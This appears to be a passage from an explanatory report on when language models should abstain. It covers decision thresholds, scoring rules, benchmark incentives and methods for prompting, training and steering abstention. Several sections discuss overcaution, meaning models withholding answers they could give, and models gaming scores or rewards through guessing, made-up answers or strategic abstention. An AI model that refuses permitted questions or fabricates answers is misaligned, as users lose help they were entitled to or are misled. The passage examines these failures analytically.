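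C. K. Chow derived this rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual modern statement of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1, rejecting a case has a loss of c, and the system should reject whenever its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. The two versions differ only in their units. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so c is 1/(1 + L). A penalty of L = 3 therefore corresponds to a c of 0.25.

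A system doesn't need an exact probability to follow Chow's rule. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, it should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as the system knows it is above 0.8.

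Falling on the wrong side of the threshold matters. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

### What caution costs in coverage

Raising the threshold removes errors but also correct answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener called this the *risk-coverage trade-off* in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). *Risk* is a system's average loss on the cases it answers, or its error rate on those cases when every error counts as 1.

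Suppose a system is asked 100 questions and accurately estimates its chance of getting each one right. That chance is 95 percent for 50 of the questions, 80 percent for 30, and 50 percent for the other 20.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total score, L = 3 | Total score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 18.5 | 18.5% | 26 | −85 |
| Those at 80% or above | 80% | 8.5 | 10.6% | 46 | −5 |
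| Those at 95% | 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 40 | 25 |

The best policy is to answer 80 questions if the penalty is 3 and 50 if it is 9, as the thresholds of 75 and 90 percent imply. Dropping the 20 hardest questions prevents 10 errors, while dropping the next 30 prevents only 6. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) attributes to Chow the general point that rejecting cases is most effective at first and becomes less so as the error rate falls.

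Developers who find it hard to say how much worse a wrong number is than no number can limit the error rate instead. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a system that must answer as much as possible while keeping its error rate to 2 percent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies this approach, in which the best strategy maximizes coverage, the share of questions answered, without exceeding a target risk. In the example of the 100 questions, the system would have to withhold every answer to meet a 2 percent limit, because even its best group has an error rate of 5 percent.

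A limit on the average error rate can let a system give answers that do more harm than good, and its users may not notice. If the limit is 10 percent, the system can answer all 50 of the easy questions and 25 of those it has an 80 percent chance of getting right, for an expected 7.5 errors in 75 answers. The low error rate on the easy questions offsets the higher rate on the harder ones. But if an error does 9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, each of those 25 answers has an expected score of −1, and the people who asked would have been better off without them. A fixed penalty per error is the better choice when different people ask the questions and each bears the consequences of their own answer.

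A system can sometimes avoid errors altogether. Suppose the true rule is on a finite list of candidates, and the system has to learn which one it is. It can keep every candidate that fits its training examples and answer only when all of them agree. The true rule is always among those it keeps, so its answers are always correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the share of unanswered cases shrinks as the examples accumulate, but that this doesn't hold in general for infinite lists. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, there are cases in which a system that must never be wrong can't answer anything.

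### Ratings out of ten

A rating can be nearly right, so penalizing all wrong ratings equally works poorly. A common alternative is *squared error*, the square of the difference between the rating given and the true one. This assumes a true rating exists, such as the average score a panel of experts would give.

If a system reports a rating m, its expected squared error is the variance of the true rating plus the squared distance between m and the true rating's mean. The mean is therefore the best number to report, and its expected squared error is the variance. If withholding the rating carries a penalty of c, the system should withhold it when the variance is greater than c. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* for penalties that can differ from case to case.

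Suppose c is 4, so that a blank is as bad as missing the true rating by two points. The system assigns equal probability to a 2 and a 9 for one website, and to a 5 and a 6 for another. Both have a mean of 5.5, but the variance is 3.5², or 12.25, for the first and 0.5², or 0.25, for the second. The system should report 5.5 for the second site, because its variance is below 4, and withhold a rating for the first, where 5.5 would be 3.5 points off whichever rating is correct.

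The result depends heavily on the choice of loss. If only an exact match counted, the system would have a 50 percent chance of being right about either site, and with a penalty of 3 it should withhold both ratings. That would be sensible for an account number, where one wrong digit is as bad as ten, but not for a rating. Squared error is limited too, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Overstating how many people an elevator can carry is much worse than understating it, so the best number to post is below the mean.

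In practice, the variance is unknown. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) proposes estimating the mean and variance from labelled examples, then using unlabelled ones to set a threshold that rejects a chosen share of cases. Cheng and colleagues instead train one component to predict the number and another to decide whether to accept it, which avoids estimating the variance directly. A builder who has only a chatbot's output could ask for the rating several times and calculate the variance of the replies, although consistent replies can still be wrong.

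### Probabilities

The case for withholding is weakest for probabilities, because a probability already expresses doubt. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through the Brier score for someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6. The penalty is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the forecaster still believes 0.6 but says 0.65, the expected penalty rises to 0.2425.

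An honest forecaster who gives a probability of p expects a penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This expected penalty is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. So if the penalty for giving no number is 0.25 or more, an honest and well-informed forecaster should always give the number.

One way to set the penalty for abstaining at exactly 0.25 is to score it as a forecast of 50 percent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) does this in a test of how models read stock charts. Some charts come with both an "up" and a "down" outcome, counted equally, so 0.5 is the best possible forecast and abstaining scores the same. On any other question, a system that abstained under this scoring would do worse than one that gave its honest probability.

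The penalty for withholding a number, c, can be less than 0.25 if someone better informed can take over. Suppose a doctor's expected penalty on some type of case is 0.10, and the doctor's time adds the equivalent of another 0.06. Then c is 0.16, and the system should hand over every case where p(1 − p) is greater than 0.16, or where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. It should keep a case at 0.9, where its expected penalty is 0.09.

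*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes medical software that gives guidance on easy cases and leaves the difficult ones to a clinician. At the time, US regulators had approved machine learning devices to work unsupervised only where the risk was low, and clinicians had to oversee every use of the others. Having clinicians handle only the difficult cases would save much of that effort.

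Passing a question to a person helps only if the person knows more than the system. Both would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, so both have an expected penalty of 0.25, and the person's time adds to theirs. If a builder set c, the penalty for withholding a number, at 0.16 for every question, the system would pass coin tosses to experts who couldn't predict them any better. The penalty has to depend on the question, and in particular on whether anyone could answer it better.

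The limit of 0.25 also depends on the system's probabilities being accurate. If it assigns probability p to events that happen with frequency q, its expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A system that gives 95 percent for events that happen half the time has an expected penalty of 0.45, so users would be better off with silence even if the penalty for silence were 0.3. The argument for always giving a probability therefore doesn't apply to a badly calibrated model.

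### Why these rules do not cover void questions

These losses, like calibration, need an outcome to compare the number with, and a void question has none.

The rule for ratings accounts only for cases in which there is something to rate. Suppose the research report has a 5 percent chance of existing, and the system would rate it 7 if it exists, with a variance of 1. Under the rule, the system should report the 7 because the variance is below 4. But that calculation leaves out the 95 percent of cases in which there is no report. Squared error can't be calculated in those cases because there is no true rating.

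A designer could choose a penalty for scoring things that don't exist, such as 25. The expected loss from answering would then be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 25 = 23.8, far more than the loss of 4 for leaving a blank. That is a reasonable policy, but the 25 comes from the designer's view of how bad it is to endorse a false premise, not from anything about accuracy.

Right-or-wrong scoring seems to work better for void questions, since a grader can mark every direct answer wrong. The system could then follow Chow's rule if p included the chance that the question is sound. For the missing report, that chance is 5 percent, so even a 90 percent chance of choosing the right score would give a p of only 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. But Wagner's experiments showed that answer confidence mostly leaves out the chance that the question is sound, so the system has to check the premise before it applies any of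 these rules.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models have set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why models still make things up (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, April 2026). Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

If a test counts only correct answers, abstaining always scores 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank guarantees a zero. It also reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring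 models that guess.

The proof assumes that some answer other than abstaining would be marked correct. This is true for an unpublished birthday, but not for a void question, unless the grader accepts a correction as an answer. If no reply can earn a point, accuracy grading gives a made-up number the same score as "there is no such thing."

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. WildBench uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains some factual errors can get 5 or 6.

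Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives GPT-5-mini a score of −4.8 and o4-mini a score of −56.2. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8 percent right, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 percent, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

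The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, the instructions might give abstaining 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because under either rule answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. A model can then guess when a wrong answer loses nothing and abstain when it loses a lot, as students do in exams.

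They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The table gives the results when the questions did not state a scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
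| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but one who used a penalty of 1 would adopt it for all four. When the questions stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the method there so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

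At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model chose to give were correct, and at 9, fewer than 90 percent. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

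Newer models do much better on a similar test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law and health, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In early 2026, only five models scored above zero on the previous version, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 out of 100. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12 percent incorrectly. The same answers would score 43 with a penalty of 3, well above the zero it would get for answering nothing, but −29 with a penalty of 9.

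Even at a penalty of 9, at least one model would score higher than if it answered nothing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a "hallucination rate" of 4.2 percent on a different test from SimpleQA. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes it as the lowest of any model that answers at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If the model gets 45 percent right, it gets about 2.3 percent wrong and would score about 24 at a penalty of 9. If it gets more right, its score is higher. Because the tests use different questions, this isn't a direct comparison with the earlier four models, but the finding that leading models do worse at high penalties than if they answered nothing is probably out of date.

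Test designers have also begun to change the incentives. Artificial Analysis now includes a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with an option to decline. This counts as an open rubric only if the model is also told how declining is scored.

### Who should set the cost

Stating a penalty for wrong answers works in a test because the examiner can choose any number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary use the value of a reply is "context specific and subjective", and that users rarely mention a confidence threshold. OpenAI's model specification ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any positive penalty, so the threshold could be 1 percent or 99 percent.

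The person who would suffer from an error has the best claim to decide how heavily to penalize it. A user who wants a rough figure for a pub quiz, for example, can reasonably ask for a guess. Most people won't specify a penalty, so the company that deploys the system has to choose a default for each use, and it usually knows whether that use is a trivia game or a veterinary service. The company shouldn't let users freely lower the confidence required to give a number when someone else bears the risk, such as a patient or a pet.

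How much harm an error does also depends on how easily the user can catch it. Artificial Analysis (2025) made this point when it launched its test, saying that models should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, but a reader given a plausible date may have no reason to check it.

So far, the scoring has valued silence at 0, which is often wrong. If silence is worth s to the user, the system should answer when p is greater than (L + s)/(1 + L). Suppose the penalty L is 3. If a vet on the phone can give the dose, s might be 0.5, which raises the threshold from 75 to 87.5 percent. If no vet is available and the owner will guess, s might be −1, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

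Too much caution can therefore do harm. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a correct answer earns 1 point, and silence earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and the developer sets the threshold at 90 percent out of caution, users lose 80 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, a net loss of 60 points. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, answering all 100 questions scores 100 points less than silence. Either mistake can do harm, but developers may be more tempted to withhold too much, since a wrong answer can cause a scandal and a missing one rarely does.

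Measures of error can also encourage models to withhold answers too often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test, at 8 percent. A model of that size can't know many of the answers, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

Combining that rate with accuracy helps, but the combined score can still fall when a model answers one more question correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent in its overall ranking and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5 percent. Suppose non-hallucination is 100 percent minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 79 questions in 100 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on the other 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57 percent. If it answers one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy rises by 1 point, but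 its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60 percent. It gains 0.10 points in the ranking for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination, so it would have scored higher by abstaining.

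## Getting a model to apply the answering rule

The answering threshold is easy to calculate once someone has decided how bad a wrong answer is, but a model still has to act on it. A builder can write the threshold into the prompt, use separate software to compare the model's confidence with the threshold, train the model to abstain, or alter the model's internal states while it runs.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

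An instruction to abstain can allow the model to withhold an answer and set how sure it must be before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured these effects separately and found that the effect of permission was very large and the effect of the stated threshold was close to zero.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, as in Kalai and colleagues' open rubric. In half the runs, Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

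At a threshold of 75 percent, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should make models abstain more often.

| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Rule only, threshold 50% | Rule only, threshold 90% | Rule and extra line, 50% | Rule and extra line, 90% |
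|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The average may have stayed flat because a rate of 93 percent leaves little room to rise, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and moved by only about 3 points. An evaluator who measured abstention at only one threshold would have seen the jump from 20 to 91 percent and concluded that the models were following the rule.

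Many individual decisions were also inconsistent with the rule. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50 percent should also decline it at 90 percent, unless its estimate of its own chances has changed. Without the extra line, up to 40 percent of a checkpoint's questions received inconsistent decisions of this kind across five thresholds, and the average was 13.5 percent. Moon allows that reading a different threshold might change a model's estimate, so some of these may not be failures.

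To check whether the models simply lacked a usable estimate to compare with the threshold, Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated that the answer had, for example, a 70 percent probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model that follows the rule should give that answer when the threshold is 50 percent and abstain when it is 90 percent. On a scale where 1 means switching perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They did better, at 0.18, on an abstract version with no actual question. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31 even with the question present, but they are the same two models whose abstention on their own answers barely moved.

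The rule's wording affected abstention more than its threshold did. With a 75 percent threshold, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35 percent abstention and another to 10 percent. An instruction that permitted "I don't know" but gave no threshold led to 55 percent.

Moon also summarises studies of larger models, which respond to the threshold more but still not correctly. Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that large models abstained more often as an instructed threshold rose, as did the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested. But GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent, where it should have withheld only answers that were almost certainly wrong. The RiskEval team, however, found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty. In the I-CALM study, the reward for abstaining affected the models' decisions far more than the penalty for an error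 did. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well follow a stated threshold better.

The most useful result for a builder is from 2025, when Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that leading models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. The last step is arithmetic, so a builder can do it in ordinary code instead of leaving it to the model.

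### Signals that software can compare with a threshold

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, since it needs no extra call to the model. But this probability reflects uncertainty about the phrasing as well as the fact. A model that is certain of the year may still split its probability between "1848" and "in the year 1848".

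To measure *P(True)*, the software shows the model the answer it has just given, asks it to pick "A" for true or "B" for false, and reads off the probability of "A". Moon also asked with the letters swapped and averaged the results, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. *P(IK)*, for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer.

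Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence, but the figures tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Eight of Moon's 12 checkpoints stated confidence of 90 percent or more for at least 93 percent of their answers, although no checkpoint got more than 61 percent of the questions right when forced to answer.

Agreement across samples is the method that worked for Apple's on-device model. A refined version, *semantic entropy*, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten samples give 1848, and 0.69 if five give 1848 and five give 1849.

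A builder with access to the model's hidden states can also train a probe for correctness. It works like Wagner's probe for false premises, except that the training examples are labeled by whether the model's answer was right.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When the system used word probability to decide which answers to withhold, 59 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. When it used semantic entropy to withhold the same number of answers, 85 percent would have been wrong.

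*Answering the Wrong Question* gives more evidence against the simplest signals. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on nine sets of questions. They counted a decision as right if the system answered when it would have been correct or abstained when it would have been wrong. Decisions based on a threshold for word probability or stated confidence were right only 48 to 61 percent of the time.

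In their alternative, a model reads the system's written reasoning without the question and reconstructs the question it seems to answer. If the reconstruction differs from what the user asked, the system abstains. For example, if the system assumed that the owner's dog weighs 10 kilograms, the reconstructed question would probably mention that weight, which the user's question didn't. This method was right 70 to 76 percent of the time and beat five others in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. Those five didn't include semantic entropy or a probe, so it is unclear whether this one would beat the better signals in Zhang and colleagues' study.

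### Setting the threshold from labelled questions

A signal can rank answers well even when its values don't match how often the answers are right. In Moon's tests, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, answering whenever P(True) was above 0.75 scored about 40 points per 100 questions lower than answering nothing. The builder first has to *recalibrate* the signal, which means finding out how often answers at each level are right.

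Suppose a builder has 400 questions of the kind users ask, with known answers. The model answers all of them, and the software records P(True) for each answer.

| P(True) | Questions | Answered correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Below 0.75 | 100 | 28 | 28% |

With a penalty of 3, the system should answer when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. If the builder treated P(True) as that chance, the system would answer the first three groups, get 238 right and 62 wrong, and score 238 − 3 × 62 = 52. But the last column shows that only the first two groups have more than 75 percent of their answers right. Answering just those gives 178 right and 22 wrong, for a score of 112, so the cutoff on P(True) should be 0.85. With a penalty of 9, it should be 0.95, because only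 the first group has more than 90 percent of its answers right.

The second group is less certain than it looks, because with 64 right out of 80, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 87 percent. At 70 percent, each answer would lose 0.2 points on average. More labels would help. When Moon recalibrated P(True) for OLMo 3 in a similar way, at a threshold of 75 percent, the system lost about 4 points per 100 questions with 100 labels but gained 2 with 200 labels and 4 with all 2,540. Labels beyond the first few hundred added little.

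Moon compared this type of threshold with the prompt containing the "I abstain" line. Scores in the table are in points per 100 questions, and a model that answers none of them scores 0.

| Threshold | Answered: prompt | Answered: software | Accuracy: prompt | Accuracy: software | Score: prompt | Score: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 3 | 5 |
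| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −5 | 1 |

The software necessarily answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the prompted models didn't. Its advantage in score was clear at 50 percent, statistically inconclusive at 75 and small at 90. At 50 percent it seems to have won by answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that it picked better ones. A perfect selector, which answered exactly the questions the models would get right, would have scored about 47 at every threshold. The software couldn't achieve most of that possible gain because P(True) doesn't rank these models' answers well enough.

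### Thresholds with an error guarantee

*Conformal* methods also choose a threshold from labelled questions, but in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. Moon cites 2025 work by Tayebati and colleagues that applies them to abstention in language models.

Suppose the builder wants the system to answer wrongly on at most 5 percent of all the questions users ask. The builder starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it until just before the following fraction would exceed 0.05:

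(wrong answers let through + 1) ÷ (labelled questions + 1)

With 400 labelled questions, this allows 19 wrong answers, because 20/401 is just under 5 percent and 21/401 is over. The first two groups in the example contain 22 wrong answers in total, so the cutoff would be a little above 0.85.

The guarantee comes from grouping the next user's question with the 400. If all 401 questions come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. A threshold that lets through at most 20 wrong answers among the 401 therefore has at most a 20 in 401 chance of letting through a wrong answer to the new question. The builder doesn't yet know whether the model will get that question wrong, so the extra 1 in the formula covers the worst case.

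The guarantee would hold even if the confidence signal, P(True), were pure noise, but in the example the system would then reach its 19 wrong answers after about 57 of the 400 questions. With the signal in the table, it could answer about 185.

The argument requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones so closely that nobody could tell from the questions themselves which came last, a condition statisticians call *exchangeability*. This condition fails if the product attracts different users, or if the builder labelled only the questions that were easy to check. Updating the model can also break the guarantee, because the recorded signals and answers came from the old version. The labels must be correct, and the builder must not have used the same 400 questions to train a probe or recalibrate the signal.

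Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee is only an average. A system could be wrong on 1 percent of questions about history and 15 percent of questions about doses and still meet a 5 percent limit overall. In this version, the limit also applies to the share of all questions, not just those the system answers. If 19 of 185 answers were wrong, about 10 percent of the answers users read would be wrong. Limiting that percentage takes a different procedure, because raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among answers. The builder can calculate an upper confidence limit on that error rate at each candidate threshold, adjusting for the number of thresholds tried.

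Moon's thresholds had no formal guarantee, but they also relied on the labelled questions being similar to the new ones, and Moon tested what happens when they aren't. One experiment recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75 percent, the system answered too much and scored about 28 points per 100 questions worse than the simple prompt. When the two datasets were swapped, the system was too cautious, which did less harm. At a threshold of 50 percent, it still beat the prompt by about 21 points. A builder who has to use questions from elsewhere should therefore prefer ones that are harder for the model than the users' questions.

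### Training a model to abstain

Training could remove the need for separate software, and it can also improve the model's answers. One method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Changing the reward for abstaining to 0.5 would raise that threshold to 75 percent, and changing it to −0.5 would lower it to 25 percent.

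Zhang and colleagues trained models with each of the three rewards, and the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46 percent of PopQA questions when abstaining earned half a point but only 38 percent when abstaining lost half a point, though the penalty should have made it answer more.

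TruthRL made fewer errors than the untrained model with a semantic entropy threshold applied by software, when both answered the same number of questions. With the standard reward, 26.9 percent of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3 percent for the threshold. The researchers found that nearly all of this advantage came from answering better, not from choosing better which answers to withhold. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, 84 percent were ones the untrained model would have got wrong, and the figure for semantic entropy was practically the same.

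That result suggests training the model only to be accurate and leaving abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe as the signal. Averaged over the three versions of TruthRL, the error rate was 1.5 points lower at the same coverage, but it was lower only on Qwen3-8B and slightly higher on the other two models. The two approaches are therefore roughly equal in quality, but a threshold lets the builder change how cautious the system is without retraining it. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so a builder should fit the probe after training.

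Moon tried to train the threshold rule into OLMo 3, using examples at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The model then answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at an untrained threshold of 30 percent, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly fixed the ordering. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the model's coverage at the 75 percent threshold from 1 percent to over 90 percent, and the version trained at four thresholds reacted the same way. A builder who trains abstention into a model needs to test it with the product's other instructions.

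These results come from one training recipe, which worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored above zero at a 75 percent threshold it hadn't been trained on. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each penalty and beat an external threshold when penalties were high. This approach might suit a product with one fixed use and a known penalty for errors.

### Training a model to notice missing information

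The questions in those experiments all had answers, and the difficulty was whether the model knew them. Other training methods from 2026 deal with questions that leave out information the model needs to answer them.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model on a single maths problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. Their method uses two copies of the same model. The first is given only the problem, and the second is also given two sentences telling it to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it isn't. The first copy writes an attempt, and training moves its word choices in that text closer to the ones the second copy would make. The researchers made ten updates, each based on 32 attempts at the problem, and supplied no correct answers.

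Qwen3-4B then abstained on 86.1 percent of unanswerable test questions in maths, history and science, up from 47.0 percent. With the two-sentence instruction alone, it abstained on 74.8 percent. But accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 90.6 to 87.1 percent, and the model abstained on 3.2 percent of them, compared with none before.

The training seems to have changed how the model used information it already had. Before training, the model identified the gap in its written reasoning for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but it answered anyway in 43 percent of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5 percent. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the otherwise identical problem, abstention didn't improve.

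Training on the payphone problem alone brought overall accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions to 86.6 percent, compared with 82.8 percent from training on more than a thousand problems. Four other unanswerable problems, each used alone, gave 82 to 84 percent, about the same as the large set, and two that the researchers' selection method ranked last gave almost no benefit. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse after one-example training than with the instruction. One example can evidently be enough, but a builder would need a test set to know whether they had picked a good one.

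*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* takes a different approach to models that notice a gap and carry on. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. They designed a reward with this formula:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning that comes after the gap is first mentioned)

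If a model mentions the gap in its tenth sentence, writes 30 more and then correctly abstains, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains after only two more, the reward is 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the models mostly cut the reasoning that came after the mention.

With the new reward, four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by 17.5 percentage points on average, and their reasoning became 44 percent shorter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a plain length penalty. But a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points, so the clearest benefit of the new reward is shorter reasoning. The prompts in these tests also warned that information might be missing, and most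 users won't include that warning.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare reasoning before giving them ordinary maths training. Each of the about 70,000 examples contained two attempts at the same problem and a stronger model's judgment of which was more trustworthy. Some examples paired a small model's correct solution with a large model's wrong one, so the trained model couldn't just favour the more polished attempt.

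Compared with standard training, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average maths score by 2.2 points and its F1 score for abstention by 5.6 points. The F1 score combines how often the model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are right. Standard maths training had mixed effects on abstention. When the prompt invited the model to abstain, the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell from 60 to 50 percent. Without the invitation, the share rose from 39 to 45 percent. A builder who trains a model to reason better should therefore retest its abstention with the product's own prompt.

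### Steering the model's internal states

*Steering* changes a model's behavior without retraining it. Like Wagner's simplest probe, it uses the difference between a model's average hidden states on two groups of questions, here answerable and unanswerable ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's hidden states as it writes pushes the model toward behaving as it does on unanswerable questions.

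Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, calculated such directions from three sets of questions. One set lacked the evidence needed to answer, one contained unsolvable maths problems, and one contained false premises. They combined the results into a shared direction and applied it to three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Abstention rose from 0–44 percent to 88–98 percent on questions that were subjective, ambiguous or had fast-changing answers. A random direction of the same size had much less effect.

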